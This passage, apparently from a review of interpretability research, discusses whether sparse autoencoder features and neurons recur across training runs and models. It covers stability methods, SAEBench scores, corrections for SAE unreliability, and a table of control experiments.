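- *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts the features in order and requires longer and longer portions of the list to reconstruct the activations. This leaves fewer equivalent ways to arrange them.
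- *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) assigns features to groups and gives each group a target for how often its features should fire.
- *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains the SAE on text that the language model itself generated.

Penalising large weights is another approach, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests.

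Greater stability can come at the expense of reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from archetypal SAEs on text. They also tried changing how the SAE's errors count during training. If e is the difference between the reconstructed and original activations and Σ is the covariance of the activations, they minimised

$$e^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,e$$

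With α = 0, this is the ordinary squared error. Raising α gives more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. For example, if the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and λ is negligible, at α = 1 an error of the same size counts 100 times as much in the second direction. A higher α could make features more stable, but explained variance fell substantially.

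The SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues built by pooling recurring features avoid this cost. To see whether the features were also more useful, they scored one of these SAEs and an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench, a set of standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
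| Removing an unwanted correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the other two. Its features recurred much more often but were not clearly better for these purposes.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and feature activations, apart from order and sign. According to the paper, the activations can differ between runs even when the dictionary appears fairly stable. An identifiable SAE would remove the seed as a source of disagreement. But agreement between runs wouldn't show that the shared features are the right ones, so researchers would still need evidence from the model.

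### Neurons need no added decomposition

A neuron is part of the model, so a match between two neurons can't come from an SAE's objective, seed or dictionary size. Universal neurons are therefore separate evidence that training produces similar units, though only for about 1 to 5 percent of neurons in the models studied.

The text could still produce matches between unrelated neurons, because a few tokens make up much of any text. Suppose neurons in two untrained models respond only to the current token, with an arbitrary strength for each token. If two tokens picked at random from the text are the same one time in a hundred, the correlation between two neurons varies about as much as it would with 100 independent observations, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 98,304 such correlations would then be about 0.4, even with 100 million tokens of text.

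Gurnee and colleagues' baseline corrects for this, because random mixtures of such neurons would correlate about as well as the best single neuron. Training is therefore the most plausible explanation for neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5, especially those that respond to syntax and topics.

### Correcting for imperfect reproducibility

Unreliable SAEs make models look less alike than they are, whereas some rival explanations for recurring features make them look more alike. If two SAEs trained on the same model share 42 percent of their features, SAEs trained on two models with identical features should also share about 42 percent. One could therefore correct for unreliability by dividing the overlap between models by the overlap within a model. An observed overlap of 30 percent between two models would become 0.30/0.42, or 71 percent.

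To see what this corrected figure means, let r_i be the probability that a retrained SAE on model A finds feature i again, and let m_i be 1 if model B has the feature and 0 if not. If an SAE on model B finds the features that B has with the same probabilities, then

$$\frac{\text{overlap between models}}{\text{overlap within model A}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

This is the share of A's features that B also has, with each feature weighted by how reproducible it is. It equals the unweighted share only if the shared features are, on average, as reproducible as A's other features.

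The difference can be large. Suppose that half of A's features have a 90 percent chance of reappearing and the other half have a 10 percent chance, so the overlap within the model is 50 percent. Suppose also that B has half of A's features, so the corrected overlap between the models should be 50 percent. If B has only the reproducible half, the measured overlap is 45 percent and the correction gives 90 percent. If B has only the other half, the measured overlap is 5 percent and the correction gives 10 percent.

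The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Both comparisons use the same type and size of SAE, the same amount of training and the same matching rule.
- An SAE on model B finds a feature that B has as often as a new SAE on model A would.
- All the SAEs start from independent seeds.
- There are no false matches.
- The features that both models have are no more or less reproducible than the others.

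The last assumption is doubtful because a feature's chance of recurring in another model probably depends on how reproducible it is. Simple features match well between models, and stable features fire more often and contribute more to reconstruction. It is safer to restrict the comparison to A's stable features. If a feature appears in at least 95 percent of new SAEs trained on A but not in an SAE trained on B, the general unreliability of SAEs probably isn't the reason, although the SAE on B could still be worse than those on A.

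A similar correction exists for correlations. If each SAE measures a feature's true activation plus independent noise, the correlation without noise would be

$$\rho_{\text{true}} = \frac{\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}}}$$

where ρ_AB is the correlation between models, and ρ_AA and ρ_BB are the correlations between two SAEs on the same model. If the SAEs on all the models are equally reproducible, the averages of Wang and colleagues (0.806 within one Pythia model) would rise from 0.725 to 0.90 for two Pythia models and from 0.681 to 0.84 for Pythia and Mamba. These values are only rough, because the formula assumes pairs chosen in advance, while Wang and colleagues selected the best match among many candidates.

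Researchers also have to measure the overlap within a model separately for each setting. For two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m from different seeds, Lan and colleagues report an average similarity score of 0.376 at the same layer, compared with 1 for an SAE matched with itself. For two L1 SAEs trained on a one-layer model of children's stories, the SVCCA score was 0.94. A score of 0.4 between two models would therefore be as high as one could expect in the first setting but low in the second.

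### Features that fail to recur

A feature without a counterpart may still correspond to something in the model, because an SAE may have room for only some of the model's features. Suppose a model has 50,000 equally useful features and each SAE learns 16,384 of them at random. Each feature would appear in only about a third of the SAEs, even though all of them are real. For the average recurrence rate to be as low as 5 percent, the model would need about 330,000 such features.

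Paulo and Belrose found that some features without a counterpart have clear explanations. But features of untrained networks can also receive high scores, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the model learned the feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested unstable features as a group by building a dictionary from those that recurred least. After brief training, it still explained less variance than an SAE trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. These features therefore make a poor dictionary on their own. One reason may be that they cover fewer dimensions than stable features, so the result doesn't show that each of them is meaningless.

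Separately trained models can also represent the same feature in different coordinates, which can hide the match. If the models differ by a rotation, as McCann argues, a low cosine similarity before alignment is not evidence that the second model lacks the feature.

Evidence that a feature is spurious would have to come from another test, such as one showing that removing the feature changes the model's predictions no more than removing a random direction of the same size.

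### What each control can exclude

The table lists the main controls and the rival explanation that each one addresses.

| Control | Example | Rival it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled matches | Li | The matches are due to chance |
| Randomly mixed neurons | Gurnee and colleagues | Any choice of axes would match as well, because many units follow the same common properties of text |
| A new random vector for each occurrence of a token | Heap and colleagues | Explanations would score well even if tokens had no consistent vectors |
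| Several SAE seeds on one untrained model | Gerasimov and colleagues | SAEs find the same features in any activations |
| A trained model against an untrained one | Lan and colleagues | Trained models only have features that untrained ones have too |
| Two untrained models against each other | *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, for image models | The architecture and the input produce recurrence without training |
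| Models with different tokenisers | Ognev and colleagues | Features recur because the models receive identical tokens |
| Independent SAE seeds | Paulo and Belrose | Features match because they started from the same weights |
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | Wang and colleagues | A weak match between models is due to unreliable SAEs |
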